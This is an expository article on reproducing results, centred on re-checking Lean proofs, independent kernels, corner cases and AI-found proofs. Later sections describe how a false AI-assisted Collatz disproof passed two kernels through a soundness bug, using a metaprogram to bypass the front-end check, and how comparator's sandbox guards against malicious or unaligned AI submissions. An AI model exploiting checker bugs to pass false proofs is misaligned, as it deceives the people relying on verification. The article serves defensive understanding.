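# Re-running proof checks, and results that cannot be re-run

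## What it means to re-run a result

To re-run a result is to repeat the procedure that produced it, using the recorded inputs. Mathematicians, programmers and scientists all rely on some form of this to check one another's work, since anyone who can repeat a procedure does not have to take someone else's word for the outcome. Some results are much easier to re-run than others. Anyone with the right software can re-check a computer-verified proof, often in seconds, and will get the same verdict. Repeating a published data analysis should be about as easy, but the code often fails to run a few years later. An experiment on patients needs new patients each time, and some events happen only once.

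Re-running can give an identical result, a nearly identical one, or a clearly different one. A student writes a ten-line formal proof that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, and a program checks it on Monday and again on Friday, accepting it both times. An analyst runs some code over a file of blood-pressure readings to estimate the effect of a diet, and a colleague who runs the same code on the same file gets the same figure, perhaps with a different last digit. A hospital tries a blood-pressure drug on 400 patients and finds an average drop of 6 points, and a second hospital, following the same protocol with 400 other patients, finds a drop of 4. The hospitals' figures can differ even if neither made a mistake, and statistical analysis is needed to tell whether the two trials agree.

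### Reproduce and replicate

The proof check is deterministic, so the same inputs and procedure always give the same output. The data analysis should be deterministic too, because engineers design digital computers that way. But Antunes and Hill (2024), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability*, warn that many scientists assume this where it isn't true, especially on large parallel machines. The drug trial can't be repeated in this way because nobody can supply the same inputs twice.

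Researchers use the words "reproduce" and "replicate", one for re-running an analysis and getting the same result, and the other for testing a finding on new data. Whole fields disagree about which word means which.

The older usage comes from Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who used computers to turn recordings of seismic waves into images of the ground below. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) traces the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 conference paper from Claerbout's group. From at least 1990, Claerbout required his doctoral students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could redo the calculation, analysis and figures with a single command. Reproducing a result in this sense meant running the same programs on the same recordings. In 2006, the biostatistician Roger Peng and his colleagues used "replication" for repeating a study with new data.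 They offered reproducibility as the minimum standard for studies that cost too much to repeat or that depend on an outbreak that is over.

According to Barba, Drummond then swapped the two words in a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper, with no justification beyond thinking it reasonable. Others followed. At a workshop in July 2011, two speakers in a row gave opposite definitions. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, adopted the swapped sense for the badges it attaches to papers. It used "replicability" to mean that another team gets the result with the authors' own artifacts (their code and data), and "reproducibility" to mean that the team gets it with artifacts it made itself. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* therefore called replication with the authors' material "a weak form of reproducibility",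 which makes no sense in Claerbout's vocabulary.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), an expert committee's report, adopts Claerbout's usage. It defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, the same computational steps, methods and code, and the same conditions of analysis. Replicability is obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announces that, after discussions with a US standards body, the society has swapped its two definitions, which brings them into line with this usage. The change applies to badges from May 2020 onwards. ACM did not alter older papers, so a "Results Replicated" badge on a paper from 2018 certifies what a "Results Reproduced" badge certifies now.

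Usage has remained inconsistent since the ACM reversed its definitions. In a small sample of well-known works on the subject, Antunes and Hill counted eight whose usage matches the old ACM definitions and four whose usage matches the new ones. Rougier, Hinsen and colleagues (2017) use a third sense in *Sustainable computational science*. For them, replicating a computational result means writing new software from the published description and getting results similar enough to count as equivalent, which need not involve new data. They add that some of their own co-authors disagree with the choice of terms.

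From here on, reproducing a published result means obtaining it again from the same data and code. Replicating a finding means testing it again with newly collected data. "Re-run" is the general word for carrying out a procedure again from its recorded inputs. Strictly speaking, the second hospital did not re-run anything, because it had the protocol but not the patients.

### Three questions to put to a result

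Re-running a result requires a record of all the inputs, a procedure fixed so that two people who follow it do the same thing, and a standard for what counts as the same outcome. That standard may be identical bits, agreement within some tolerance, or, where each run involves chance, agreement between the distributions that many runs produce.

In the diet analysis, the obvious input is the file of readings, but the National Academies also ask researchers to record the operating system, the type of hardware and the versions of the software libraries the code uses. If the code draws random numbers, for instance to estimate a margin of error by resampling the data, the seed that starts the random-number generator is also an input. The code contains only part of the procedure if an analyst deletes three odd-looking readings by hand in a spreadsheet, because a colleague will not find that step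 in the program. According to Rougier and colleagues, re-runs most often fail because parts of the software or data have disappeared, nobody has a computing environment close enough to the original, or the instructions are not sufficient to make the software work.

The National Academies consider it reasonable to expect bitwise identical results, equal in every bit, from most computations, but they allow for exceptions. Two runs of a large parallel calculation may round differently and produce equally credible approximations to the correct value, so the sensible test is whether they fall within an accepted range. If the analyst did not record the seed, even that test may be too strict for a single pair of runs, and a colleague would have to run the code many times and compare the spread of the answers. *Reproducibility definition*, an online note on research software, describes bitwise comparison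 as easy but too strict, since a harmless difference in one decimal place counts as failure. It describes checking whether the output still supports the same inference as meaningful but hard, since experts have to argue it out. Whichever test one picks, it should be chosen before the second run, because someone who sets the tolerance afterwards can make almost any two numbers agree.

Rougier and colleagues point out that a matching figure rules out several common slips, such as a mistyped parameter, the wrong input file, or a newer version of the program than the one the paper describes. The code may still contain a mistake, because the same mistake would produce the same wrong figure both times.

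The answers are quite different for the drug trial. The two hospitals can share a written protocol that fixes the dose, the timing and the rules for admitting patients. But the patients are inputs that no one can store, and doctors and nurses vary in how they carry out the protocol, however carefully they read it. Identical results would be surprising, as the National Academies say of any two studies of the same question. They also note that replication may be a matter of degree rather than success or failure. So the hospitals compare their estimates, 6 points and 4, taking into account the uncertainty around each.

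Agreement between two trials is evidence about the drug, because the trials had different patients, different staff and different luck. Agreement between two runs of one program is less informative, because very little could have gone differently. Rougier and colleagues similarly rate a fresh implementation of software that gives equivalent results as a much stronger sign of quality than a successful re-run of the old one, since two teams are unlikely to make the same serious mistake independently. Disagreement, however, is easier to trace in a deterministic procedure. If it gives two different outputs, an input or the procedure itself must have changed, and one can look for the change. If two trials differ, the cause may be chance, the patients or the staff, and nobody may ever find out which.

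### Proof assistants, scripts, terms and kernels

The answers to all three questions are clearest for the student's proof because of how the software works. People write mathematical statements and proofs as code in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Mathematicians use Lean most; other proof assistants are Rocq (until recently called Coq), Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light.

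Lean defines addition on the natural numbers by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. So n + 0 = n holds by definition, but 0 + n = n has to be proved by induction. For 0, the statement is 0 + 0 = 0, which is an instance of the first rule. If 0 + k = k for some number k, then 0 + (k + 1) is (0 + k) + 1 by the second rule, which is k + 1 by the assumption. The statistician Pietro Coretto takes this example from Terence Tao to show how much detail a formal proof demands (*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, 2026).

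The student types the proof script, which contains a command to start the induction and a command or two for each case. A practised user can make it very short. The assistant uses the script to build the proof term, which is the complete formal proof as a data object, with every step spelled out. The kernel, a small program inside the assistant, then accepts or rejects the term. This separation matters because the commands can be elaborate software with bugs of their own, and the script may come from an AI system that nobody has reason to trust. Neither affects the verdict because, as Coretto explains, the kernel checks the derivation that the commands generate and not the commands themselves, so a faulty derivation fails however it was produced.

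A kernel can stay small because the mathematics, such as definitions of the real numbers and theorems about integrals, is kept in a separate library. The proofs in that library have already passed the kernel, and a new proof may draw on hundreds of thousands of them without adding a line to the checking program. HOL Light's kernel is short enough for a patient person to read. *Trusting Computations* (2012) reports that it is 200 lines long and still expressive enough for any proof in modern mathematics.

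Now the three questions. The inputs are the statement, the proof term, the definitions and earlier theorems that the term refers to, and the software itself. All of these are files, so someone can record them completely, which no one can do for a patient. The procedure is the kernel's set of rules. The outcome is a single yes or no, and there is no tolerance to argue about. Coretto calls the result deterministic and the same on every machine "running the same software". That last condition carries some weight, because libraries and proof assistants change from month to month and a script that worked in February may fail in October. Coretto ships his own proofs with the exact versions they need. (There are also tools that replay a stored proof term through a kernel without the script.)

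The student learns nothing new by running the same kernel on the same files again, unless there was a hardware fault. But someone else who runs it no longer has to trust that the student ran it and reported the result honestly.

### Proofs that people can only read

Most mathematical proofs are informal, written in prose and symbols for readers who know the field. In *Truth, Proof, and Reproducibility*, Gray and Marwick (2019) describe proofs as "necessarily reproducible" and contrast them with modern data analyses, which often are not. One of their examples is a proof that between any two different real numbers there lies a third. Given x < y, take the midpoint (x + y)/2. Adding x to both sides of x < y and halving shows that the midpoint is greater than x, and adding y instead shows that it is less than y. Any reader can follow this and reach the same conclusion, and in that sense the proof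 is reproducible.

But readers check an informal proof in different ways. Gray and Marwick imagine one who stops to ask whether the argument still holds if both numbers are negative, and who convinces himself by thinking of numbers as steps to the left and right. Another reader might not ask, or might ask something else. Gray and Marwick say that the work of checking depends on the reader's preparation, since the published text leaves out the informal work behind it. By the second of the three questions, then, an informal proof hardly has a fixed procedure. Two careful readers who both accept it have done different things, and both may have missed the same gap. "Necessarily reproducible" therefore describes formal proofs better than informal ones.

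Coretto writes that an ordinary proof in theoretical statistics "cannot be rerun and can only be inspected", typically by a referee. If authors submitted Lean files with their papers, the kernel would check the steps, and referees could spend their time on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim and whether the result matters. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network* (2018) makes an earlier version of this argument. Mathematicians write an informal proof for a particular audience. People outside that audience may be unable to check it, and even those inside it can miss mistakes, whereas software can check a formal proof on its own.

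The difference already has practical effects. POPL, a research conference on programming languages, invites authors to submit supporting material for accepted papers, which is evaluated separately. For its 2021 meeting, it welcomed software, test suites, mechanised proofs and anything else that supported a paper's claims, except proofs on paper, because the evaluators lacked the time and expertise to review them carefully. They could evaluate a machine-checked proof of the same theorem because the kernel does much of the checking that would otherwise require expertise.

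### Wittgenstein on reproducing a proof

The idea that a proof must be repeatable is older than proof assistants. In notes from 1937 to 1944, published as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein made repeatability part of what a proof is by requiring that a proof be surveyable. *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (Mühlhölzer, 2006) explains that in part III of the *Remarks*, this means people can reproduce the proof with certainty, the way they reproduce pictures. A person copying a simple drawing can see whether the copy matches. If no one can see whether two long derivations match, then on Wittgenstein's view they are not yet proofs.

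The requirement fits Wittgenstein's wider account of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Philosophy of Mathematics*, he denied that the path of a proof exists before someone constructs it. If so, two copies of a proof can only be copies of each other, and whether they are the same proof would have to depend largely on the ability to make the same construction again.

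Wittgenstein used this against the attempts to found mathematics on logic or set theory. Such systems can express ordinary arithmetic, but even a modest calculation becomes enormous in their basic notation. For example, nobody can tell by looking whether two rows of several thousand strokes represent the same number. Mühlhölzer finds two arguments here. The first is that it is unclear what would make two patterns of this size the same. The second is that when people make the patterns surveyable, say by counting the strokes and writing the totals in decimal, they use techniques from outside the foundational system, which therefore cannot be the whole foundation.

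Computer-generated proofs are an obvious difficulty for this view. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) deals with proving that a sorting network, a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that puts any input in order, is as short as possible. The proof works by generating candidate networks and discarding those that another candidate makes redundant. A record of the reasons for discarding them covers about 70 million cases and fills 27 gigabytes. No one will ever read it or copy it out with certainty. The paper instead appeals to the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program be able to verify every computer-generated proof. If that standard is good enough, a proof does not have to be something a person can reproduce.

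A defender of Wittgenstein has a partial reply. Computers copy 27 gigabytes with near-perfect reliability and can compare two copies bit by bit, so the pattern is, in a clear sense, the same each time. But that comparison is a technique from outside the proof, as counting the strokes was, and his second argument still holds: people who trust such a proof rely on more than its axioms and rules. Anyone who accepts the sorting-network result must, however, give up the demand that a person do the reproducing. When Wittgenstein wrote, the only way to reproduce a proof with certainty was for someone to work through it. Coretto cites Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who distinguish proof in the logical sense, which a kernel can verify, from proof that a mathematician can understand, and point out that with AI there can be one without the other.

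## How a formal proof is checked again

The student's proof that 0 + n = n is short enough to follow from the keyboard to the kernel. In Lean, the script could be four lines:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg (· + 1) ih
```

The first line states the theorem, and the other three are instructions for proving it. The `induction` command splits the problem into a case for 0 and a case for k + 1. In the case for 0, `rfl` (short for reflexivity) stands for the claim that the two sides are equal once Lean has computed them. In the other case, `ih` is the induction hypothesis, 0 + k = k, and `congrArg (· + 1)` adds 1 to both of its sides.

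Lean runs these commands and assembles the proof term. Leaving out some detail, the term is:

```
fun n => Nat.rec (Eq.refl 0) (fun k ih => congrArg (· + 1) ih) n
```

`Nat.rec`, which has replaced the `induction` command, is the principle of induction written as a function. It takes a proof for 0, a way of turning a proof for k into a proof for k + 1, and the number n, and returns a proof for n.

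The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the theorem. For 0, the term contains a proof of 0 = 0, while the case to prove is 0 + 0 = 0. The kernel computes 0 + 0 by the first rule of addition and gets 0, so the two statements match. It checks the case for k + 1 in the same way, using the second rule, and accepts the theorem.

In both cases the kernel had to compute before it could find the match. Expressions that match in this way are called definitionally equal, and the kernel treats them as interchangeable without a proof. Almost every way a re-run can fail to give the same verdict comes from these comparisons.

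### Replaying a stored proof

If the student re-runs the script on Friday, Lean again runs the commands, builds the term and passes it to the kernel. Replay skips the commands, so its result doesn't depend on what they would do if run again. When Lean builds a project, it saves the finished definitions and proof terms in .olean files, and a replay tool passes them back through the kernel.

Because the .olean format is internal to Lean, a tool called lean4export writes the same terms in a simpler text format, in which later lines refer to earlier ones by number. The export includes everything the theorem depends on, so the student's file would also contain the definitions of the natural numbers, addition and equality. A program that can read this file needs no other part of Lean to check the proof. This lets other people write independent checkers, which are separate from the official kernel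 and need not share its bugs.

Replaying the proof term through the official kernel repeats the same procedure on the same input. An independent checker runs a different procedure on that term, so if it also accepts the term, that is better evidence than a replay. Rougier and colleagues value a new implementation of scientific software above a re-run of the old one for the same reason.

### What each check rules out

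*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes four checks of increasing strength. The right check depends on whether the proof's author is honest or malicious. Honest authors may make mistakes or use tools with bugs. Malicious authors try to mislead the user or break the system, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group.

The weakest check is to look at the editor, which shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The mark rules out an unfinished proof of that theorem, accidental bugs in the proof commands, and the use of `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof to be filled in later. But the mark covers only that theorem, so it would still appear if the student's proof had used a lemma from another file and that lemma's proof contained `sorry`.

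To find such gaps, the student can type `#print axioms zero_plus`, which lists every axiom that the theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. Lean records a `sorry` anywhere in the chain as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Much ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms: one says that equivalent propositions are equal, one is the axiom of choice, and one concerns quotients, which are sets formed by treating related elements as the same. Any other name on the list is an extra assumption, and the theorem is established only if that assumption holds. The student still has to trust that the people who wrote the imported libraries were honest.

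That trust matters because Lean lets users write their own proof commands, which run as ordinary programs. A malicious command could use low-level functions to add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. A tool called lean4checker catches this by replaying the stored .olean files through the kernel. It also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, such as when it processes several proofs in parallel. The manual recommends running it automatically as part of a project's routine tests.

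However, lean4checker assumes that the .olean files are well formed, and an attacker could craft one that isn't. A determined attacker could do more damage, because building someone else's project runs their commands on one's own computer. The Lean Language Reference points out that after such an attack, further checks on that machine provide little assurance.

The strongest check, comparator, is designed for such attackers. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, called the challenge. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of the export, replays the proof, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, comparator needs lean4export and a program called landrun, and can also use nanoda, an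 independent checker written in Rust. The manual reserves this check for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI.

Even then, the user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator and its sandbox, and that the checkers don't all have bugs that let the same bad proof through. The user must also have written the right statement in the challenge file. None of these tools can check whether `0 + n = n` is the theorem the student meant to prove. This can be much harder to judge in a research paper, where the statement may depend on dozens of definitions.

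### What a replay costs

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs proof checkers for Lean on a common set of tests. On 28 November 2026 it had 36 entries. Rust was the most common language, with 13, but people have also written checkers in Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and TeX, the typesetting language. Some entries are variants of one another, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, which come from the same version of the same code.

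The largest test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the export is 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines long. The official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes and uses 9.9 GB of memory. The fastest entry, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds and uses about half the memory. So anyone with a good laptop can re-check the whole library without trusting that its contributors reasoned correctly.

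The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each checker executes, using a fixed rate of 6 billion per second so that results from different machines are comparable. The official kernel executes about 12 trillion instructions to check Mathlib, and nano-lean about 380 billion. The calculation does not account for time saved by spreading work over several processors, so the actual wait can be shorter. Checking the whole library with both of the checkers that comparator supports, the official kernel and nanoda, would take about 50 minutes of computed time.

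Of the 36 entries, 25 accept Mathlib. Two reject it, five decline to process it, three run out of time and one crashes. Many of these entries are incomplete or experimental, so the rejections are not much reason to worry about Mathlib.

A program that accepted every file would pass a test made up only of valid proofs, so the arena includes 97 invalid proofs as well as 150 valid ones. The official kernel gives the right answer on all 247. Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof, and three of those nine also accept Mathlib. The other 22 checkers that accept Mathlib accept none of the invalid proofs, although several decline a few.

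### The Navier–Stokes and Euler test

One of the arena's larger tests is called navier-stokes-euler. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Euler equations describe the motion of fluids without viscosity. For both, mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach unlimited speed in finite time. For Navier–Stokes, this question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

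OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal AI system had proved that this can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof and also reported a result for the Euler equations without a force. CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the repository's description, lists formal proofs of both results and instructions for checking them with comparator. The arena's test has the same name and covers the same two subjects, so it is almost certainly OpenAI's proof. OpenAI credits a separate team, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with earlier work on the Euler equations with a force, but that work would not account for the Navier–Stokes half of the test.

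The export is 1.5 GB. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* records that the official kernel accepts it in 11.2 minutes, a third of the time it takes to check Mathlib. Altogether 27 entries accept it, the fastest in about 16 seconds of computed time. Six decline it, two run out of time, and one, lean4lean, rejects it after 76.4 seconds.

Lean4lean is a version of the kernel written mostly in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it follows the official kernel too closely to count as independent and probably shares some of its bugs. Lean4lean accepts Mathlib and rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but it also rejects seven valid ones, including the Navier–Stokes and Euler test. Five of the seven are performance tests, designed to require a lot of computation. Lean4lean rejects each of these in under a second, whereas the official kernel takes 2 to 19 seconds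 to accept each one.

lean4lean seems more likely to have failed on a heavy computation than to have found a false step in OpenAI's proof. The arena counts the rejection as lean4lean's error. The 27 acceptances don't settle the question, because several of those checkers share code. Someone would have to find the declaration that lean4lean rejects and see which comparison failed. This is possible because the disputed step is in the file and each checker will give the same result when re-run.

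### Proofs on which good checkers disagree

A checker can accept or reject 30 of the arena's tests without losing points. These tests are corner cases that, as far as anyone knows, don't affect whether Lean can prove something false and rarely come up in practice. On 25 of them, at least one checker accepts and at least one rejects.

They exist because no program can decide every case of definitional equality, the relation in Lean's theory that defines which expressions count as equal. Each kernel therefore implements an approximation. A kernel may accept that A equals B and that B equals C but reject that A equals C, in which case the equality it implements is not transitive.

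Collares (2024) gives a short example, which he credits to Mario Carneiro, whose master's thesis analysed Lean's theory. Take a function that returns 1 whatever its input, but define it by recursion on a proof h that the recursion must eventually stop. The kernel can evaluate the function only if it can see how h was built, and if h is merely an assumption, there is nothing to see. The evaluation gets stuck. Now take h apart and put it back together, giving a proof h′ whose outermost step is visible. Three equations are then in play:

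- The function applied to h equals the function applied to h′. The kernel agrees, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.
- The function applied to h′ equals 1. The kernel agrees, because it can now do the evaluation.
- The function applied to h equals 1. The kernel does not agree, because it would have to think of h′ for itself.

The arena contains a more complex case of the same kind. Of the 36 entries, 31 accept the step that swaps one proof for another, 33 accept the step that evaluates, and none accepts the two steps combined. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc-left"* explains that a checker can confirm the swap at once if given both sides, but no algorithm can produce the other side when given only one. The kernel also can't keep expanding h, because each expansion makes the expression longer and the process would never end, according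 to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"*. Quotients cause a similar failure, and all 36 entries reject the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-quot"*.

Checking is still repeatable, because the same kernel fails in the same place every time. But a rejection means only that the kernel could not confirm the equation from the term it received, and the equation may still be true. An author can usually fix the problem by writing the middle step into the proof.

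In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/subject-reduction-redex"*, the term contains a note that spells out the middle step of a comparison, so a checker never has to compare the two ends directly. The official kernel accepts this term. Simplifying it by a routine computation step removes the note, and the official kernel rejects the simplified term, as the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/subject-reduction-reduct"* shows. A mathematician would regard the two terms as the same argument. To be sure of getting the same result again, one therefore has to keep the exact term, because the kernel may reject an equivalent one.

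The result also depends on the checker's version. Of the entries, 24 accept the term with the note, 10 reject it, and two give no result. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepts the term, while the development version of 14 November 2026 rejects it. These two versions give opposite results on seven of the 30 corner cases, including this one. The other six concern rules about when Lean should treat an object as equal to one rebuilt from its own parts, and in all six the development version accepts what version 4.35.0 rejects. Coretto's condition that everyone run the same software therefore matters even for the kernel alone, although an ordinary theorem is very unlikely to depend on any of these cases.

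### Time limits

A checker may also fail to reach a verdict. On two of the corner cases, version 4.35.0 runs out of time, while the development version accepts them and some other checkers reject them. A longer time limit would not always help, because Lean's kernel loops forever on a comparison posted by Adjedj (2023). Since no program can decide every comparison, any checker that always stops must sometimes stop without an answer.

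A proof check therefore has three possible outcomes: yes, no and no verdict. The Lean Kernel Arena and the better checkers keep "no verdict" separate from "no". A checker exits with code 1 if it finds a proof invalid and with code 2 if it declines to judge, as a dummy entry described in the arena's *always-decline* shows. The checker evmlean declines whenever a proof would exceed its resource budget, according to the arena's *Checker "evmlean"*. If a checker reported running out of memory as a rejection, two people with different computers could get contradictory verdicts on the same valid proof.

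A time limit can also make the same proof pass on one run and fail on another. If a checker stops after 60 seconds, a proof that takes 50 seconds on a desktop may take 70 on an old laptop, and even the desktop may miss the limit if it is busy with something else. A checker that stops after a fixed number of steps stops at the same point on every machine. Lean does something like this for proof scripts. It measures the work of a command in "heartbeats", which count memory allocations rather than seconds, so a command that exceeds its limit on one computer should exceed it on another. The Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing* also uses heartbeats to pick out proofs that take a lot of computation to compile, for a benchmark on shortening Lean proofs.

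### Native evaluation

Some proofs contain a computation that would take the kernel too long to check by expanding definitions step by step, as it did with 0 + 0. Suppose the student wants to prove that a table of ten million entries contains no duplicates. Lean offers a shortcut called native evaluation, which compiles a test for duplicates into machine code, runs it, and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom.

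The kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the computation, so the theorem now depends on the correctness of Lean's compiler and the library's fast routines. Library authors can replace a function's definition with separate, faster code that should give the same answers. If that code ever gives a different answer, native evaluation can "prove" something false. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside well-tested commands, where the code is fixed and people have vetted it. It advises more caution when users apply native evaluation freely.

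Replay can't remove this dependence, because external checkers don't include Lean's compiler and so can't repeat the computation. The manual advises against using native evaluation in any proof that needs that level of checking. The `#print axioms` command shows when a proof relies on it. Up to version 4.28, the command listed a single general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, however many computations the proof contained. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each computation, so a reader can see exactly which results are being trusted. Someone could then re-run those computations separately, but that would be a test of a program, and its result would still depend on the compiler and hardware working correctly.

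### Scripts that stop working

The student's script may fail next year even though nothing is wrong with the proof. Library maintainers rename theorems, change definitions and improve the automatic commands. A script that uses a "simplify" command relies on whatever simplification rules the library has at the time. If a new rule simplifies the expression one step further, the next line may have nothing left to do, and Lean reports an error.

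The exported term avoids this problem because it contains no instruction to simplify anything and includes its own copies of the definitions and theorems it uses. The checker usually doesn't have to match the version of Lean that produced the export, either. For example, the official kernel from Lean 4.35 accepted the arena's Mathlib export, which came from Lean 4.36. One exception is Lean4lean, which is sensitive to the version of Lean it was built with because it compares the most basic definitions in an export with the expected ones.

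An old exported proof term that still checks shows that the theorem followed from the old definitions. To use the theorem with the current library, a mathematician needs a proof that refers to the library's current definitions, which means repairing the proof script. An archive should therefore keep both the term and the script, with a note of the versions, because the term is easier to check again and the script is easier to change.

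Results are harder to check again when they come from tools that rely on SMT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or establish that none exists. To verify software, a tool such as Dafny uses the solver to check whether any input could make the program behave incorrectly. If the solver establishes that none could, the tool reports success. Usually nobody keeps a proof term, so anyone who wants to check the result again has to rerun the solver's search.

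The solver chooses what to try next using rules of thumb that can depend on details irrelevant to the mathematics, such as the order of the assumptions or the names of the variables. Renaming a variable or adding an unrelated function to the same file can make a proof that used to take two seconds run past its time limit. Mariposa, a research tool for measuring this instability, shuffles the assumptions, renames the symbols and changes the solver's random seed, then counts how many of the altered versions still succeed. A stable proof should succeed in every version, because the mathematical problem is the same.

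The solver may be deterministic, in which case it should succeed or fail the same way each time it is given the same file, the same seed and a limit in counted steps. But software changes constantly, so a guarantee that holds only for an identical file doesn't much help the people maintaining it. One remedy is to have the solver write out a certificate, a record that lets others check the answer without repeating the search. Lean's `bv_decide` command, which handles arithmetic on fixed-length binary numbers, uses an outside solver to find the answer and produce a certificate, which a program written in Lean then checks. The checker uses native evaluation for speed, so users must again trust the compiler.

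### Random search and a repeatable check

OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof describes a search that nobody could repeat exactly. About 10,000 AI agents worked at the same time, exchanging messages, running code and reading from a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI reports that the work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

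The company also changed the conditions while the agents worked. The model was still in training, and OpenAI moved the agents to a newer version when one became available. After other agents solved the Euler problem, OpenAI gave their solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and reassigned more agents to the task. It also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Even with every prompt on record, a second attempt would probably go differently and might not succeed.

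The formal proof doesn't depend on any of that history. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Anyone can now check it with the official kernel in 11.2 minutes, without the model, the messages or OpenAI's cooperation. The result of the check is the same even if the agents reached the argument through lucky guesses or wrote false things to one another. The person checking still has to read the theorem statement and decide whether it matches the Millennium problem, but this is much less work than reading the whole proof.

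Public competitions already rely on this separation. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization accepts solutions to a list of hard problems and verifies them automatically with comparator. Comparator needs the statement and the submission, and the number of attempts it took to find the proof does not affect the verdict.

Separating the search for a proof from the check helps only when the search succeeds. OpenAI initially set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, and a failed attempt at one of the others leaves no proof term to replay. Checking proofs also can't confirm how often a system succeeds. If a company says that its model proves 60% of the theorems in some set on the first try, an outsider can use the kernel to check each published proof, but can't learn from it how many attempts the company made or left out. To test that figure, someone has to run the search again,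 with all its randomness, and compare success rates over many attempts.

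## When every re-run agrees and the result is still wrong

Even if the checker accepts a formal proof on every re-run, we can conclude that the theorem is true only if we assume that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. Anyone who doubts this can run a second checker, but then has to assume that the two don't both wrongly accept the same false proof. In 2026, people found false proofs that passed Lean's official kernel, and a few that also passed an independent checker. The formal statement also has to mean what its author claims, because a kernel checks only the statement it is given.

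### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about repeating one step on a positive whole number: halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. After nearly a century, nobody has proved it or found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. But the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, so it established nothing about the conjecture. The Lean developers explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

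The bug concerned inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or k + 1 for any natural number k already built. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside some other type, as when a user defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. To handle the list, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a special-purpose version of "list of trees", and works with that.

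Some types take a "phantom" parameter, which plays no part in building their elements. This parameter drops out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel did not check it separately, so an author could put a meaningless expression there. Once the kernel had accepted a definition containing such an expression, an author could derive a contradiction and, from that, any statement, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

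People who write ordinary Lean proofs would probably never have run into this bug. Lean's front end, which processes what they type, does check these expressions and reports an error. The proof's author had to bypass that check with a metaprogram, which runs inside Lean and can send a definition directly to the kernel.

A bug in Lean 4's kernel let a false proof past all of Lean's usual safeguards. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used it to build a proof that 0 = 1. Lean listed no axioms for the proof, and the replay tool accepted it. An attacker could exploit the bug even against comparator, according to the release notes *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

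Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but the version that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old and had its own bug. Lean can group several pieces of data into a structure, and a projection is an expression that takes one piece out. The old nanoda did not verify that a projection named the right structure for the value it was applied to. The Collatz proof had a mismatched projection in the place that the official kernel did not check, so both checkers accepted the definition.

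Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer fixed it, about a week before anyone reported the bug in the official kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that people were finding several bugs of this kind at once because AI models had recently become good enough to find them.

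### Finding the cause

Because the kernel is deterministic, everyone who checked the Collatz proof with the affected version got the same wrong answer. Brossard packaged the proof of 0 = 1 in a container, a bundle of software that includes the exact version of Lean, so anyone could reproduce the false result with two commands.

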